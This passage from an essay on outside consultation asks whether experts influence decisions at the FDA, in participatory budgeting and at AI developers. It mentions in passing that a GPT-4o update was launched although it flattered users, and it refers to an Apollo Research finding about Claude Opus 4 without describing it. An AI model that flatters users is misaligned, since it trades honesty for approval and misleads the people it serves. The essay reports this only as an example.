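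Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement between the FDA and its advisers. The advisers may convince the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

The second explanation is plausible because FDA staff write briefing documents for each meeting, and advisers can learn from them which way the agency leans. The most useful cases to study would be those where the staff had put a clear view in writing, the committee disagreed, and no new evidence arrived before the decision. If the FDA usually changed its mind in such cases, that would be good evidence that the committee influenced it.

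The third explanation is harder to test. About half of the members at a typical meeting are temporary, invited for their expertise on that subject. If the FDA chose them to get the answer it wanted, they should agree with it more often than permanent members do. Chaudhry and colleagues found agreement of 87.5% for temporary members and 80.7% for permanent ones, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in 88 meetings. KFF Health News' *An Expert Panel Exists To Give Advice To FDA Over Drug Approvals* (2019) reports that Zhang and colleagues found disagreement was no more common when panel members had conflicts of interest.

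Recent meetings have made the choice of committee members more of an issue. In July 2026, the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members shortly before it was due to review two drugs, and the FDA could wait until two days before the meetings to name everyone taking part, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. Also in July, another panel narrowly supported broader use of four peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the vote a victory for the health secretary's agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If the FDA follows that vote, researchers will count it as agreement whether or not the panel changed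 anyone's mind.

The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6% of those approved in 2021. An agency can therefore agree with its advisers nearly nine times out of ten while making most of its decisions without them. In RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*, researchers ask whether the FDA has stable, transparent criteria for referring a drug to a committee.

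*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets Daval and colleagues' findings more cynically. In its account, the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids calling them back before a controversial reversal. The FDA does cite supportive votes in public, as it did when authorising a COVID-19 vaccine for children. But the voting data don't show motives, and an agency might also skip a second meeting because the first took months to prepare.

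Changes of leadership also make it harder to tell whether expert review changed a decision. The FDA twice rejected Replimune's melanoma drug, most recently in April 2026. Its commissioner and the head of the responsible division then left, a committee discussed the drug in July, and the FDA approved it in August, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. The committee may have persuaded the new leaders, or they may have called the meeting because they were already open to approving the drug.

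### Being heard and getting one's way

A developer could avoid these problems by asking participants whether the consultation was worthwhile, but people can be much happier with one process than another even when both lead to almost the same decision.

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, ran an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money from a development programme. Each village proposed two projects, such as a road or a water supply, one from the whole village and one from its women. Olken randomly assigned villages to choose their projects either at the programme's normal meeting, which typically drew between 9 and 15 representatives and local leaders, or by a vote open to every adult. All the villages listed possible projects in the same way, so only the method of making the final choice differed.

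Voting had no effect on the type of project that villages chose as their general project. It moved the women's projects to poorer parts of the village, but also brought their type closer to what village leaders said they preferred. Olken suggests that leaders may have had more control over which ideas got onto the list in poorer areas, in which case people there were voting on options that leaders had helped select.

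The effect on opinion was much larger. Villagers who could vote were more satisfied with the programme and the chosen project, thought the choice fairer, and were more willing to contribute labour or materials. This was true even of the general project, whose type had not changed. It also remained true after Olken adjusted for the project's features and how well it matched each person's preferences. He found no systematic evidence that village leaders had compensated people in other ways.

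The villagers had real power over the decision, and the small meetings may already have been choosing projects that most people wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that the villagers were fooled. Because it compared two ways of deciding, it also can't show what would have happened if officials had asked for opinions and then decided alone.

A laboratory study by the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) comes closer to that situation. They gave students a task and set a goal for how much work each should do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some could give it only afterward, and others could not give it at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke after the decision, when it was too late to change it, still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

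People seem to value being heard partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. That is a good reason to listen to them, and being heard may make them more willing to accept a decision they dislike. But it also means that participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that they influenced the decision. If an AI company reports that 90% of the people at its forum found it worthwhile, they might have said the same even if the company had made its decision a week before it.

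Participants' dissatisfaction is no better than their satisfaction as a measure of influence. An expert whose warning delayed a launch by a month may be angry that the delay wasn't six months, while an expert whom the company politely ignored may leave satisfied. Organisers can use ratings to find out whether participants understood the material or felt able to speak, but they have to look at the decision to measure influence.

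### Which predictors carry over to AI companies

Cheap requests succeeded more often than expensive ones in Spanish towns and in American regulation, and the same is probably true at companies. The effect may well be stronger at an AI developer, which bears the cost of a delay itself, whereas a council spends taxpayers' money. Outside funding raised a Spanish proposal's chance of full implementation from 31% to 49%. A government or foundation could likewise pay for extra tests of an AI model, but it seems very unlikely to compensate a company for sales lost during a delay.

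Support inside the organisation probably matters for AI developers too. Anthropic accepted much of Apollo Research's finding about Claude Opus 4, for example, and its own staff had seen largely the same behaviour. An outsider's finding can still matter in such a case, because if a company's safety staff want a delay and its product staff don't, an independent result may settle the argument. Researchers who knew only that the safety staff already agreed would underestimate the outsider's contribution.

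A developer could borrow from participatory budgeting by committing resources before it knows what outsiders will ask for. For example, it could set aside three weeks between the end of outside testing and the earliest possible launch. A flaw that takes two weeks to fix would then cause no further delay, so managers would have less reason to dispute it. Evaluators who repeat a test after the developer reports a fix would play a role similar to that of residents who monitor a budget.

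The advantage businesses had over other commenters may take a different form with AI companies, which depend on large customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere. A lone user or a small charity has much less to bargain with. Dwidar's result suggests that users and charities would do better to approach a developer as a coalition with varied members.

The number of people who hold a view may influence a company more than it influenced the EPA. Companies want to know what their customers like, and OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update partly because users in a trial seemed to prefer it. But a company might give little weight to objections from thousands of people who would never have bought its product.

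### No electorate and no duty to give reasons

The Spanish councillors were elected, yet they still preferred proposals that were cheap and suited their own plans. Elections evidently don't prevent officials from choosing proposals selectively, but Font and colleagues could not test the effect of elections because every council in their sample had them. A company has no electorate, so it can probably choose selectively more easily, though no study here directly compares companies with councils.

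Companies also face pressure from employees and customers. Google closed its AI council after its employees protested, and customers can switch to a competitor. But employees and customers may not care about the same things as the people a product harms, who sometimes neither work for the company nor buy from it.

A bigger difference is probably that most AI developers have no legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. An American agency that ignores a serious objection risks having a court throw out its rule, so it has a reason to address even comments it dislikes. A developer that ignores an evaluator usually risks only bad publicity, and only if the evaluator is free to speak. The finding that agencies respond to good evidence may therefore depend on legal pressure that most AI companies don't face.

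The FDA's 88% figure is an even less reliable guide to how an AI developer would behave, because the FDA rules on other companies' products. When it follows a vote against a drug, the manufacturer bears most of the cost, whereas a developer that follows such advice rejects its own product. The drug manufacturer is a better comparison. Like a developer, it may hire outside experts and has an incentive to want their approval, but it still has to convince the FDA before it can sell the drug.
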